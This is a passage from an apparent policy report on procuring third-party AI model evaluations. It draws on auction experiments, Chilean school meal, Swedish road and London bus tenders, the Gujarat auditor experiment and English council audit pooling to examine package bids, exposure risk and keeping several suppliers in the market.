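Kokott, Bichler and Paulsen, who proposed a penalty on offers for the whole order, also ran an experiment on economies of scale. In *First-Price Split-Award Auctions in Procurement Markets with Economies of Scale*, 285 students in Munich bid in groups of three, over 20 periods, for an order that the buyer could give to one supplier or split equally between two. The whole order cost each supplier between 100 and 140. Half the order cost 67% as much as the whole with strong economies of scale, and 52% as much with weak ones. In both cases, the total cost was lowest when the lowest-cost supplier filled the whole order.

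Two of the formats allowed package bids. In one, suppliers submitted sealed prices for half the order and for all of it. In the other, the buyer's offers for half and for all of the order started low and rose until a supplier accepted one. If that supplier took only half, the other half went to a sealed tender. The third format auctioned the two halves one after the other, without package bids. In the table, "efficient" gives the share of auctions in which the lowest-cost supplier won the whole order.

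| Format | Buyer's bill, strong economies | Efficient, strong | Buyer's bill, weak economies | Efficient, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, packages allowed | 115.6 | 86% | 114.1 | 88% |
| Rising offers, packages allowed | 117.5 | 77% | 118.0 | 76% |
| Halves in turn, no packages | 146.3 | 87% | 118.6 | 71% |

With strong economies, the buyer paid 26% more without package bids than with sealed package bids. When three suppliers' costs for the whole order are drawn evenly between 100 and 140, the lowest averages 110. Half the order would cost that supplier 73.7, so if it bids its full cost for each half, it charges 147.4 for work it can do for 110. With a package bid for the whole order, it only has to beat the next supplier, whose cost averages 120. Students bid slightly below that.

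So package bids saved this buyer a great deal of money, whereas they cost the buyer slightly more in the Maryland and Virginia experiment. The rule on low bids probably explains much of the difference. Kokott and colleagues did not let students bid below cost, so no supplier could ask less for the first half in the hope of winning the second. This protected suppliers from losses, but the buyer paid more as a result. Elmaghraby and Larson allowed such bids, and the suppliers bore the losses. An evaluator that refuses loss-making contracts is closer to the Munich students, while one that badly needs work may be closer to the participants in Maryland and Virginia.

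The Munich students were also cautious after winning the first half of an order. For a supplier with a total cost of 110, finishing the order would cost only about 36 more, while no rival could bid below 67. The best response to the rivals' likely costs was a bid of about 74 on average, but the students' average bid was 69.9. Many gave up some profit to be sure of winning the second half, bidding at or near 67, which was certain to win. With weak economies, they had less profit to lose and some bid higher, so the buyer ended up with two suppliers in 21% of auctions.

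With strong economies and sealed package bids, a single supplier won the whole order every time. This was efficient, but it left the other two suppliers with nothing, which is less welcome for a field that wants to keep several firms. Real buyers often prevent this by deciding beforehand to have more than one winner. Kokott and colleagues studied a year of tenders by a large European electronics manufacturer and found that it had done so in about 81% of its split-award auctions. Only 5% of the split-award auctions allowed package bids.

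Alcalde and Dahm (2016), in *Dual Sourcing with Price Discovery*, suggest how a buyer could keep two suppliers without paying more. They support the design with proofs and don't test it in a laboratory. The two cheapest suppliers each win a share of the order at their own price, and the shares depend on how far each price is below the buyer's budget. With a budget of 150 and prices of 100 and 125, the first supplier is 50 below the budget and the second is 25 below. The second supplier's share is half the ratio of its margin to the first's, which is a quarter of the order. When more than two firms bid, the lowest losing price replaces the budget in this calculation. A third bid of 130 would reduce the second supplier's share to about 8%, so the second supplier has a strong reason to bid lower. When the third firm is competitive enough, the buyer pays less than it would in a standard auction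 with one winner.

The proofs assume that a supplier's cost per unit is the same at any volume, which leaves out fixed costs. An evaluator bidding under this rule would not know whether it would receive 8% of the work or most of it. The rule would give the buyer a second supplier but bring back the exposure problem.

### Choosing which package to offer

Laboratory results have mostly favoured package bids when items are worth more together. *An Experimental Test of Flexible Combinatorial Spectrum Auction Formats* (Brunner, Goeree and colleagues, 2010) found this for a format that the American spectrum regulator had developed, although the package formats differed in efficiency and revenue. *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding* (Kagel, Lien and Milgrom, 2013) found an important exception in a setting that resembles the bus depot.

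The bidders in the experiment were buyers, as in a spectrum sale. A "global" bidder wanted all four or six items, and two "local" bidders each wanted a different half. To use anything it won, a bidder had to pay a fixed shipping cost of 70 to 90 if global or 10 to 30 if local, against item values of up to 120. Prices rose in rounds. In some auctions bidders could make package bids, and in others they bid for each item separately and risked winning only part of a set. The experiment began with 116 students at Ohio State University and produced 603 auctions.

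Efficiency was higher with package bids when the best outcome was obvious, with the global bidder winning everything or each local bidder winning its own half. On a scale where a random allocation scores zero, efficiency for four items was 97.9% with package bids and 88.2% without. For six items, the difference was smaller, at 90.8% with package bids and 88.9% without. When the best outcome was less obvious, with the global bidder sharing the items with one or both local bidders, package bids did worse. Efficiency for six items was then 88.2% with package bids and 93.2% without.

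The problem was that bidders considered few packages. A global bidder in a six-item auction could bid on any of 63 packages, but bid on only about 12 over the whole auction. Once prices had made a smaller package more profitable, students bid mostly on that one, but they still bid often on the package that matched their role. That package contained more items and so had a higher total price, and the auction tended to pick it when a student had bid on both. When bidders compete item by item, a bid for a whole set is also a bid for each part of it, so they can't overlook the right combination in this way.

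Some packages would probably be obvious to an evaluator, such as biology tests for every developer. But it might never offer to test only three developers, even if leaving a fourth to a rival were the cheapest arrangement. A buyer that knew enough about evaluators' costs could reduce this risk by drawing up a short list of likely packages and asking bidders to price them.

With package bids, Kagel and colleagues mention only eight cases of a bidder ending an auction with a loss, out of more than a thousand results for individual bidders. Without package bids, bidders made less money but still profited on average, so the exposure problem was milder than in Elmaghraby and Larson's first format. In the cases with an obvious best outcome, separate bidding lowered bidders' combined profit by 7.6% of the value of the best allocation and raised the seller's revenue by 5.3% relative to a competitive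 benchmark. In a tender, the equivalent would be a lower price for the buyer and lower margins for the firms. Kagel and colleagues had no good measure of how severe the exposure problem was, so they could not say how much of the difference it explained.

The threshold problem hardly appeared. If local bidders had been relying on each other to outbid the global bidder, those who lost would often have finished with profitable bids still unmade. That happened in 21% of cases with six items, against 37% for losing global bidders. Instead, many local bidders bid on items that were worthless to them to raise the price the other local bidder would have to pay, then dropped out of the bidding for those items. Over a third of all local bids were of this kind, and a local bidder ended up winning something it did not want in only 3 of 572 cases. The tactic raised a bidder's chance of winning by about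 11 percentage points.

This tactic would be risky for an evaluator to copy. A biology firm would have to offer cyber tests that it could not carry out, to push the cyber firm into lowering its price. In a sealed tender the biology firm would have no chance to back out, and even in an open one its reputation would suffer if the developer accepted the offer.

Some bidders also appeared to hold back to help one another, which matters for any field with only a handful of firms. During training for one series, a student remarked that bidders with low values might as well drop out early to help the others. In that series, 18 of 96 auctions ended suspiciously soon, mostly with large profits for two or three of the bidders. Across the experiment, early endings cut the seller's revenue by about half and roughly tripled total profits. This happened even though the experimenters reshuffled the groups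 after every auction. Evaluators that met the same two rivals in every tender would find it easier to learn to hold back.

### Students have no payroll

All these experiments used fixed costs, or economies of scale, that disappeared when a bidder won nothing. A student who won no work in a round paid no costs and started the next round as well equipped as before. The results therefore apply most closely to a firm like the bus operator, and much less to one with a sunk fixed cost.

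The students also had little to lose. Elmaghraby and Larson gave each of them $10 to start and promised that nobody would finish below zero, and the lowest-paid student went home with about $7. At Ohio State, the experimenters subtracted most of the starting balance at the end, so students could lose only about $2 of it in a session before further losses stopped reducing their pay. Real owners might bid more carefully because their own money is at stake, or more recklessly if another year without a contract would close the firm anyway. These experiments cannot show which tendency is stronger, because nobody in them could go bankrupt.

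A larger limitation is that the experiments were short. Thirty rounds in Maryland or Virginia took about 90 minutes, and Elmaghraby and Larson drew new costs for everyone every six rounds, so a student with a bad draw soon got another. A specialised evaluator that goes a year without enough work has to pay its biologists from reserves or let them go, and it may not find others when demand returns. None of the experiments included staff who could leave, skills that faded or newcomers who had to build a test suite before bidding. A more realistic experiment would charge every bidder a fixed cost in each round, remove those who ran out of money, and compare how many remained under single contracts, package bids and minimum guarantees.

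### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best-known experiment on a common fund involved working audit firms in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor each year, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this system for 233 plants chosen at random from a sample of 473.

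Plants in the new system could no longer choose their auditor. The experimenters assigned one at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff from independent agencies also visited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements (back-checks). In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how well their figures agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in their chimney emissions, when the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution,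 by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations compared with plants under the old one, and the plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts.

These are strong results for the package of reforms, but they can't be attributed to pooled payment alone. Random assignment stopped plants from replacing strict auditors with lenient ones. The fixed fee ended competition on price, which may have made it easier to pay for proper measurements. Back-checks made it risky for auditors to file false reports, and they could also earn a bonus for accuracy. Every plant in the new system received all of these changes together, except the bonus, which was added for all of them a year later. The experiment therefore has no group in which only the source of the money changed. If a fund paid the auditors but each plant still chose its own, auditors would still have a reason to please the plants.

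The experiment also measured honesty and pollution, and did not test whether audit firms became more likely to survive. Presumably, a fixed fee removes the risk of a ruinously low price, and an honest auditor no longer has to fear that a plant will hire another firm. Random assignment still leaves the amount of work to chance. Good and bad draws largely cancel out when there are hundreds of plants and many audits per firm, but not when there are few clients. If a common fund for AI evaluation assigned six contracts at random between two firms, each firm would face the same odds as in the earlier example with six single awards, unless the fund also gave it a minimum guarantee.

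Gujarat's auditors were also close substitutes, since they took the same kinds of readings at every plant. A fund could not sensibly send a cyber specialist to test a model's knowledge of biology. It would have to draw firms separately for each risk area, and some areas may have only one or two.

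## Evidence from real auctions: school meals, road surfacing, buses and water works

A few governments have for years let firms make package bids for public contracts, including those for school meals in Chile, bus services in London and road surfacing in Sweden. Economists have used these bids to estimate how much a firm saves by winning several contracts together and how much of that saving reaches the buyer. They have learned less about whether package bids keep firms from losing money, because tender files record the prices firms offered but not what the work later cost them.

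### How much a larger package saves

The Chilean government spends about half a billion dollars a year on breakfast and lunch for 2.5 million schoolchildren. It divides the country into about 100 districts and auctions a third of them each year, on three-year contracts. About 20 firms take part. Officials check each firm's finances and management, then accept the set of sealed bids that covers every district at the lowest total price. The meals are standardised, so firms compete on price.

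*A combinational auction improves school meals in Chile* (2002) credits the system with savings of about $40 million a year. But the reform that introduced package bids also made the process more transparent and brought in software to find the cheapest combination of bids, so this figure does not measure the effect of package bids alone.

Olivares and colleagues got closer to an answer by analysing all the bids from 1999 to 2005. They compared the many prices each firm quoted for different combinations of districts in the same auction. Simply comparing packages with single districts across firms would have been misleading, because a firm that happens to be cheap in one area will tend to bid for several districts there, and its packages will look cheap for that reason.

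Size alone lowered the price per meal by about 6% for a package of eight districts. Food makes up about half of the cost, and firms buy most of it centrally, so they get larger discounts on larger orders. Neighbouring districts can also share a warehouse, which lowered the price a little further. For three districts of three million meals a year each, the discount was about 4.5% for size and another 1.3% if they were close together. Both kinds of discount levelled off at about seven districts.

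A low package price does not prove a low cost, so Kim (2014) estimated the firms' costs from their bids in *Design and Evaluation of Procurement Combinatorial Auctions*, a dissertation that includes joint work with two of the Olivares team. Kim estimated how rivals were likely to bid, then calculated what costs would have made each firm's bids its most profitable choice. By this estimate, real savings explain 79% to 86% of the package discounts and amount to as much as 5% of cost. The auction came within about 2% of the cheapest possible allocation and left the firms with margins of about 5%. The method assumes that firms made the most profitable bids they could, which students in laboratory auctions often failed to do. However, the Chilean firms had years of practice, and many used computer programs to prepare their bids.

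These figures give a rough idea of how serious the exposure problem would be in Chile without package bids. A firm that priced one district as part of a package of seven, but won only that district, would lose about as much as its usual margin. This would make the contract a poor one but would hardly ruin the firm, because much of its cost is food and kitchen labour, which it pays for only as it serves meals. An evaluator has far more fixed costs to spread over its contracts, so it would lose more by winning too few.

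### Packages chosen by suppliers and by the purchaser

The Swedish Road Administration bought resurfacing once a year in each region. The work requires expensive machinery and often a mobile asphalt plant near the site, so a second job nearby costs less than the first. Lunander and Lundberg, in *Combinatorial Auctions in Public Procurement*, explain that the ideal amount of work differs between firms and changes with their spare capacity. Firms were therefore tempted to agree to divide the roads among themselves and to overcharge. The authority began accepting package bids in the early 2000s partly to reduce this temptation.

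*Different Design* (Lunander and Lundberg, 2012) compares 44 contracts from 2009 to 2011 in two partly adjacent regions. In Mälardalen, firms could bid only on single contracts. In Mitt, they could also bid on packages if they quoted a separate price for every contract in the package. Almost the same firms bid in both regions. Tonnage explained most of the variation in bid prices, so Lunander and Lundberg converted every bid into a price per tonne of asphalt.

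Package bids in Mitt were about 10% lower than bids in Mälardalen, after allowing for price changes between years. Single bids for contracts of the same size did not differ significantly between the regions, so firms do not seem to have raised their single bids to make their packages look attractive. Some of the 10% difference may be due to contract size, because firms asked less per tonne for larger contracts and the average contract was about 29,000 tonnes in Mitt, against 21,000 in Mälardalen.

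The authority also saved much less than 10%. In 2010 it accepted bids worth €17.8 million in Mitt, where the lowest single bids would have cost €18.2 million, a difference of 2.1%. Package bids won 89% of the contracts that year, but they did not change who won, because the winning firms had also made the lowest single bid on each contract. Across twelve Swedish tenders for roads, cleaning, elderly care, buses and flights, the average saving, calculated the same way, was 2.4%.

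The change most relevant to bundled evaluations came in 2011, when the authority in Mitt drew up the packages itself. Until then, suppliers could combine any contracts they liked, up to a maximum number. In 2010, with nine contracts on offer and a maximum of five, they had 372 possible packages to choose from. In 2011 the authority offered six packages and accepted no others, and the number of package bids fell from 43 to 12. Suppliers had asked an average of €81.93 per tonne for the packages they chose themselves, 6% less than the €87.31 they asked for the authority's packages. Single bids did not change significantly between the two years, so a general rise in prices is unlikely to explain the difference.

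The largest package also shrank from five contracts to three, the total volume of work fell by a fifth, and five firms bid instead of six. A smaller package spreads the cost of a plant over less asphalt, so it might have been more expensive per tonne no matter who chose it. The bids from 2009 offer a partial check, because suppliers chose their own packages that year and could include at most three contracts in each. The table compares average bids in Mitt, in euros per tonne at 2010 prices.

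| Year | Who chose the packages | Largest package | Number of package bids | Average single bid | Average package bid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Suppliers | 3 contracts | 16 | 81.45 | 67.75 | 17% |
| 2010 | Suppliers | 5 contracts | 43 | 91.44 | 81.93 | 10% |
| 2011 | Purchaser | 3 contracts | 12 | 88.94 | 87.31 | 2% |

Suppliers offered attractive packages in 2009 under the same limit of three, so the limit alone probably doesn't explain the poor offers of 2011. The authority capped package discounts at 10% in 2009 and 2010, so part of the 17% difference must come from which firms made package bids and which roads they included. The evidence also comes from very few bids (sixteen and twelve).

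Prices were probably higher because the authority knew its roads but not its suppliers' plants and workloads. Five firms could have made 30 bids on the six packages but made only 12. They could also still bid for single contracts. Firms can't do that when the buyer offers only a bundle, so a badly chosen bundle could cost more than it did in Sweden.

This does not contradict Aryal and colleagues' finding that regional bundles cut the price of internet service for New Jersey's schools. That study compared a buyer-set bundle with separate contracts, and even in Sweden the purchaser's packages were slightly cheaper than single bids. A buyer's grouping can be better than none but still worse than what suppliers would have chosen. If developers give evaluators a short list of likely packages, they should therefore also accept other combinations.

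### Discounts that do not reflect savings

London's bus operators also gave discounts for packages, but probably not because the routes were cheaper to run together. Cantillon and Pesendorfer collected the bids from 179 auctions, covering 674 routes, held between December 1995 and May 2001. When operators discounted a package of two to four routes, the discount averaged 5.7%. Their companion paper, *Combination Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2006), reports that combination bids won about 30% of all routes. Cantillon and Pesendorfer estimated the operators' costs by the method that Kim later extended to Chile, and found little evidence that combining routes saved money. On average, a combination cost slightly more than its routes would have cost separately.

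Their explanation is garage space. A typical garage holds 50 to 100 buses and serves about eight routes, and each additional route costs more as the garage fills up. The chapter on London counts operators as potential bidders only if they had a garage within five miles of one end of a route. Its estimates therefore apply to firms that had already paid for a garage, and much less to an outsider that would have to open one, so they don't contradict the earlier example of an operator that needs two routes to pay for a depot. Many operators gave no package discount, and for them the method can only set an upper limit on the saving.

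An operator may offer a discount on a bundle of routes even when running them together doesn't lower its costs, because its bids for single routes compete with its bid for the bundle. In an example adapted from Cantillon and Pesendorfer, an operator can run each of two routes at a cost of 5. It has one rival on each route and knows that one will bid 7 and the other 15, but not which. If it bids for the routes separately, its best bid is just under 15 for each. It then wins the route where its rival bid 15 and makes a profit of nearly 10. If it bids just under 22 for the pair, and more than 15 for either route alone, it always wins both and makes nearly 12. The buyer pays about 22 in either case, but the rival that bid 7 loses its route.

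This danger to specialised firms is different from the threshold problem. A specialised firm with a low price for one contract loses it because a larger firm has tied that contract to another where competition is weak.

Chile may have had a few cases of this. Firms there gave larger discounts for combining a district in Santiago with one in the extreme south, more than 2,000 kilometres away, than for combining two districts in Santiago. Savings on transport can hardly explain the difference. In 2000 a medium-sized firm won an isolated southern district in a package with three districts from another region. When Olivares and colleagues recalculated the result from the same bids without the southern district, the firm won nothing. They suggest auctioning the most remote districts separately.

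Lunander and Lundberg describe a cruder version, which they call predatory bidding. Suppose a local firm bids modest prices for three of four contracts, and only a large firm bids for the fourth. The large firm asks 1,000 for each contract alone and 1,000 for all four. The buyer would have to pay 1,000 for the fourth contract anyway, so the package is its cheapest option and the local firm wins nothing. A generalist evaluator could do the same if it alone offered tests for some unusual risk. It could set a prohibitive price for those tests on their own, but offer them in a reasonably priced package with biology work that a specialist would do for less.

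Buyers can guard against this by purchasing the uncontested work separately or by limiting the discount. The Swedish city of Östersund estimated that providers of elderly care could save at most 5% by combining contracts, and refused larger discounts. To set such a limit, a group of developers would need to know roughly how much evaluators save by doing several contracts. If it set the limit too low, specialised firms with high fixed costs could not offer the discounts that package bids are meant to allow.

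### Joining unlike work

The school meal, road and bus auctions each involved one kind of work in several places. In *(Un)bundling Infrastructure Procurement*, Estache and Iimi studied what happened when governments combined two kinds of work in one contract. Their data come from 70 tenders for aid-financed water and sewage projects in developing countries. Some contracts were for building treatment plants, some for laying pipe networks, and eight for both. The table gives the average number of bidders, the average bid as a multiple of the engineers' estimate, and the share of bids from joint ventures.

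| Work in the contract | Tenders | Bidders per tender | Bid relative to estimate | Joint ventures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plant only | 21 | 5.4 | 1.19 | 28% |
| Pipe network only | 41 | 5.7 | 1.05 | 22% |
| Both | 8 | 3.1 | 2.28 | 67% |

The average price of the joined contracts is unreliable because it rests on 24 bids that ranged from 0.13 to 11.3 times the estimate. Estache and Iimi therefore compared contracts statistically, allowing for size, country and the possibility that difficult projects attract fewer firms. They found that bids were higher when fewer firms competed, and that doing both kinds of work under one contract brought no clear saving and, in several versions of the analysis, raised the cost. Eight joined contracts are too few to measure the increase, and governments may have joined the work on projects that were unusual in other ways.

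Two-thirds of the bids for joined contracts came from joint ventures, so many specialised firms still took part by finding a partner with the skills they lacked. However, partners have to coordinate their work, and only about three bidders competed for each contract. The extra cost of joining the work was especially clear among small contracts and the very largest ones. Estache and Iimi think small contracts attract local firms that can do only one of the two tasks.

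Contracts for biology tests for several developers resemble the Swedish road contracts, although the evaluator saves less when the developers differ more in their security rules and in how they give outsiders access to their models. A contract for biology, cyber and deception tests on one model is more like a contract that combines a treatment plant with a pipe network.

The comparison with water works is imperfect because different kinds of test could share the work of agreeing terms, satisfying the security staff and learning to use a developer's system. If this preparation takes longer than the testing, one contract for all three risk areas could save money. The saving depends on the size of the shared cost. In Chile, firms saved much more from buying food in bulk than from sharing local warehouses, and transport and administration made up only about 9% of their costs. Nobody has published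 a similar breakdown for AI evaluators, but scarce expertise is probably a larger expense than setting up access. If so, packages across developers would usually save more than packages across risk areas.

London's full garages suggest a limit to those savings. An evaluator with three biologists cannot test four models in the same fortnight, and may have to hire expensive temporary help or rush the work. A package covering several developers would therefore need testing dates that the evaluator could manage, but developers set those dates by their own release plans.

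Timing also affects how much protection a package bid gives. London's contracts began eight to ten months after the award, so operators could order buses once they knew which routes they had won. The short testing windows in AI evaluation leave little time to hire a team after an award.

### Keeping several suppliers in the market

Chile limits each firm's share of the work in several ways. In each auction, a firm may take between two and eight districts, depending on its finances. It may not hold contracts for more than 16% of the country's school meals at any time, and there are separate limits for each region. Each auction must also have a minimum of about ten winners.

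These limits seem to cost the government very little. Olivares and colleagues recalculated every auction without them, using the same bids, and the total price fell by only 0.3% on average. Firms might have bid differently without the limits, so the true cost could be higher. But the 16% limit lets a firm serve about seven districts in an auction, and serving more than that brings no further savings from size. A much lower limit would have prevented firms from making those savings. For AI evaluation, a sensible limit would depend on how many contracts a firm needs to cover its fixed costs. In the earlier invented example, a firm needed three of the six contracts, so every firm would have made a loss under a limit of two.

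Small firms won regularly in Chile, making up about 28% of the bidders and submitting 22% of the winning bids. About half of all winning packages contained only one or two districts. The government also benefited later from having more firms at work. Firms that already served a nearby district bid about 2.3% less than others, and four additional such firms lowered everyone's prices by about 3%. When officials considered relaxing the 16% limit, Olivares and colleagues argued that the loss of competition would outweigh the savings.

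Without a limit on how much one firm can win, a single package bid can win every contract. In 2006 the Swedish Social Insurance Agency tendered 42 cleaning contracts for its local offices and let firms bid for any combination. Twenty-two firms took part, and one won all 42 contracts with a package bid. It had also made the lowest individual bid on 35 of them, so the package gave it seven contracts that would otherwise have gone to rivals. The agency paid 5% less than if it had accepted the best individual bids. Under a limit like Chile's 16%, at least seven firms would have shared the work. It was exceptional for one firm to win everything, and across the twelve Swedish tenders, package bids made the distribution of contracts only slightly more concentrated.

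None of these studies followed the losing firms to see whether they survived. The closest figure is from Chile, where about three firms entered the market and three left each year. Olivares and colleagues do not say whether the firms that left had lost money, or whether fewer would have left under different rules. Kim's margin of 5% is an average estimated from bids, so some firms could have done badly. The Swedish and water-project studies do not estimate profit.

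A supplier that wins a package still faces some risk, because the buyer may order less work than expected. The operations research society INFORMS (2009) reports that firms in Chile's school meal auctions quote prices for several levels of demand, so they lose less if a teachers' strike closes the schools. An evaluator could similarly ask for a higher price per test when a developer orders fewer tests, which would reduce its losses if the developer postpones a model or cancels some of the tests.

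## Evidence from pooled buyers: English council audits and medicines

School meals, roads and buses each had a single public buyer. AI developers are separate organisations, so a closer comparison is a group of buyers that hand their purchasing to a common body. Nearly every council in England buys its yearly audit this way, and two large tenders held five years apart give some idea of what happened to the firms that won and those that lost. Governments have also pooled their purchases of medicines and vaccines, and economists know more about how pooling affected prices in those cases.

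### How English councils buy an audit

An English council must have an independent firm audit its accounts every year. It can appoint the firm itself or opt in to a national scheme run by Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company that belongs to the Local Government Association. Police and fire bodies can join too. Cardiff Business School's *Review of lessons learned by Public Sector Audit Appointments Limited* reports that 484 of the 494 eligible bodies opted in for the first five-year period, which began in April 2018. Their most common reason was to save the time and effort of appointing an auditor.

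PSAA signs the contracts with the audit firms and sets a "scale fee" for each body. Each body still pays for its own audit, but it doesn't choose the firm or negotiate the price. The scheme therefore pools demand and works much like a common fund.

PSAA divides the work into lots by value, without naming the councils in each lot. A firm might bid for 18% of the national total and learn which councils it will audit only after winning. PSAA's *Auditor Appointment process 2017* lists the principles for assigning firms to bodies. PSAA puts independence first, then tries to balance five other principles, including giving each firm a mix of authority types, considering where its offices are, and keeping the same auditor where possible. Only seven bodies objected to their auditor in that round, and PSAA accepted five of the objections. As in the Gujarat experiment, the audited organisation does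 not choose its auditor, but PSAA assigns firms by judgement rather than at random.

So a firm that wins one of the lots knows roughly how much work it will have for five years, but not how difficult the work will be. An AI evaluator that won a fifth of a pooled contract would be in a similar position if it did not know which developers it would deal with.

### Two tenders, five years apart

In 2017 PSAA offered five lots, the largest with 40% of the work and the smallest with 6%. It added a sixth lot with no guaranteed work, as a reserve in case the other winners had conflicts of interest. Eight firms or consortia bid. PSAA's *Procurement outcome 2017* lists the winners of the five main lots as Grant Thornton (£14.6 million a year), EY (£10.9 million), Mazars (£6.6 million), and BDO and Deloitte (£2.2 million each). A consortium of two other firms won the reserve lot. Price and quality each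 counted for half the score. PSAA was able to cut scale fees by 23%.

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, bid but won nothing, although it had audited local bodies until then. It told Room151, a local government finance website, that it had scored highly on quality (*6m savings on audit fees prompt quality concerns*).

Most councils were pleased with the lower cost at first. In Cardiff Business School's survey, 79% of the 116 finance officers who answered said so, but 46% worried that fees might now be too low for a good service. The larger audit firms warned that lower fees, more regulation and councils' financial troubles were making the market less attractive.

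PSAA tried to make its second tender, in 2022, easier for firms. It offered 13 lots, the largest of which held about 18% of the work, and raised the weight on quality to 80%. PSAA also let firms name the areas they were least able to cover, and paid them 30% more for any audit it gave them there. Firms could state the most work they could take on, which let them bid for many lots without winning more than their staff could handle. Newcomers could bid for "development lots" of simpler audits.

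Even so, the first bids covered only about 90% of the work. *Lessons Learned Review* (Machin, Austin and Herbert, 2023), an outside evaluation that PSAA commissioned, reports that finding enough auditors took several rounds and considerable effort. Only ten suppliers held the registration needed for local audits in England, and three of them did not take part. PSAA (2022) eventually placed 99.5% of the work with six firms, which was enough because council mergers had slightly reduced the need for auditors. It told councils to expect total fees to rise by about 150%, so a body that had paid £40,000 would pay about £100,000.

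| | 2017 tender | 2022 tender |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies in the scheme | 484 | 470 |
| Winners | Five firms, and a consortium with no guaranteed work | Six firms |
| Largest lot | 40% of the work | 18% |
| Share of the two largest firms | 70% | 58.5% |
| Weight on price | 50% | 20% |
| Work covered by first bids | All | About 90% |
| Change in fees | 23% cut in scale fees | Rise of about 150% expected in total fees |

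Two of the 2017 winners, BDO and Deloitte, won no work in 2022. KPMG returned with 14% of the work, and two new firms, Bishop Fleming and Azets, took 7% between them. The number of firms had therefore hardly changed, and the work was less concentrated than before. The shortage was of auditors rather than firms, so counting firms would not have revealed it.

### Late audits and the official explanations

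The National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported in 2021 that 87% of local bodies had received their audit opinion on time for 2017/18, the last year of the old contracts. For 2018/19, the first year of the new ones, the figure was 57%. It later fell almost to nothing. For 2022/23, just one body in a hundred met the deadline for publishing audited accounts, as Eichler (2026), in *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*, reports. (The deadline moved more than once over these years, so the figures are only roughly comparable.)

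The government cleared the backlog by setting "backstop" dates, by which auditors had to give an opinion whether or not they had finished. Many could only issue a disclaimer, meaning they had too little evidence to form a view. PSAA's *August 2026 update* (2026) reports that auditors had delivered 440 of 457 opinions for 2024/25 by the end of July 2026. But only 5% of English local authorities had submitted audited accounts for that year on time, according to Civil Service World's *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year* (2026). Lepper (2026), in *Survey reveals audit still struggling*, reports that PSAA's chair gave MPs a stark warning about the system in June.

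Sir Tony Redmond's 2020 review of local audit for the government found that fees were at least 25% below what the work required and that there were too few experienced auditors. It also criticised the lack of a single body in charge of the system. At a UK Parliament hearing where Redmond also gave evidence, the committee's chair said that members had worried since before the pandemic about whether councils could pay enough to get the right people. By 2023, finance officers and audit firms were telling Machin and colleagues about much the same problems. One of their main concerns was a shortage of key audit partners, the senior auditors who may sign off a council's accounts. In Hansard's *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill (Eleventh sitting)* (2025), a minister called the system "broken" and blamed fragmentation and a lack of capacity and skills.

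None of them proposed to end central purchasing, and English councils will have a more powerful central buyer than before. The resulting law received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 (PSAA, *May 2026 update*, 2026). It created a Local Audit Office, and PSAA's staff should move there by April 2027. Under the government's *Local audit reform*, the office will appoint auditors, coordinate the system and oversee quality. It launched at the start of December 2026, a day after the local government ministry published its plan for a simpler and more sustainable system (MHCLG, *Overhauling the local audit system*, 2026).

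In the meantime, PSAA has supported its existing suppliers by extending all six firms' contracts by two years, to cover audits up to 2029/30 (PSAA, 2025). It has also approved a one-off, ministry-funded charge of 7% of the 2024/25 scale fee to cover firms' costs in dealing with the backlog.

### How much of this was due to pooling

Pooling seems to explain little of the 2017 fee cut. About 80 NHS trusts that had been in PSAA's scheme had to appoint their own auditors from 2017/18, and their fees fell by 19% on average. The few local bodies that opted out of the national scheme obtained similar cuts. Cardiff Business School concludes that the pool still did better overall, partly because bodies that bought alone had to pay for their own tenders. But fees fell only about 4 percentage points more for bodies that joined the pool than for the trusts, and some of that gap could exist because auditing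 a hospital differs from auditing a council.

Central purchasing also predated 2017. PSAA had taken over its staff and fee structure from the Audit Commission, a public body that had appointed councils' auditors for decades. Fees had been falling since 2012, partly because the Commission was doing less. The long history of central purchasing suggests that it did not ruin the market on its own.

Low fees are a more plausible cause of the late audits, but stricter regulation came in at nearly the same time. Firms set their prices before June 2017. In January 2018 the government contractor Carillion collapsed, less than a year after its auditor had approved its accounts, and the accounting regulator then pressed audit firms harder. Firms had to do more work for a lower fee. They could ask for extra payment, but they complained that this took too long. Either low fees or stricter regulation could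 explain why the share of audits finished on time fell from 87% to 57%, since both affected the 2018/19 audits. The government's decision to bring the deadline forward by two months does not explain the drop, because the earlier deadline already applied to the 2017/18 accounts.

The shortage of staff appears to be a separate problem from low fees. The fee increase after 2022, which applied from the 2023/24 audits, should have helped if low fees were the only obstacle, but very few of the 2024/25 accounts were on time. This is weak evidence, because auditors take years to train and the firms were also working through a backlog. Still, one person told Machin and colleagues that everyone was "pinching staff from each other", which higher fees can encourage without increasing the number of auditors.

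Pooling probably made matters worse in some ways. Almost every council's price was fixed on the same date for the same five years, so when costs rose, a firm had hardly any recently priced council work to offset the old contracts. With separate buyers and staggered contracts, prices would have adjusted sooner, although each buyer might have paid more.

Bidders also did not know which councils a lot would contain. Several firms told Machin and colleagues that they had raised their prices for this reason, and one major firm did not bid at all. One firm said it was nervous "bidding for work when you don't know what you'll get". This is close to the exposure problem, although here firms feared winning the wrong contracts more than winning too few. PSAA could not easily have named the councils in advance, because a new conflict of interest can rule out a firm at any time. Machin and colleagues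 suggest that PSAA could tender the most difficult audits separately, and early enough to move any left without an auditor into the main tender.

PSAA was also in a weak bargaining position for such a large buyer. The law requires it to appoint an auditor to every body that has opted in. PSAA's *Procurement outcome 2022* points out that England, unlike the rest of the UK, has no public auditor to step in if firms refuse the work. PSAA therefore had to accept almost any price the last few firms asked. A group of AI developers that had promised to have every new model tested could face the same difficulty in a risk area with only one or two evaluators.

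### Medicines and vaccines

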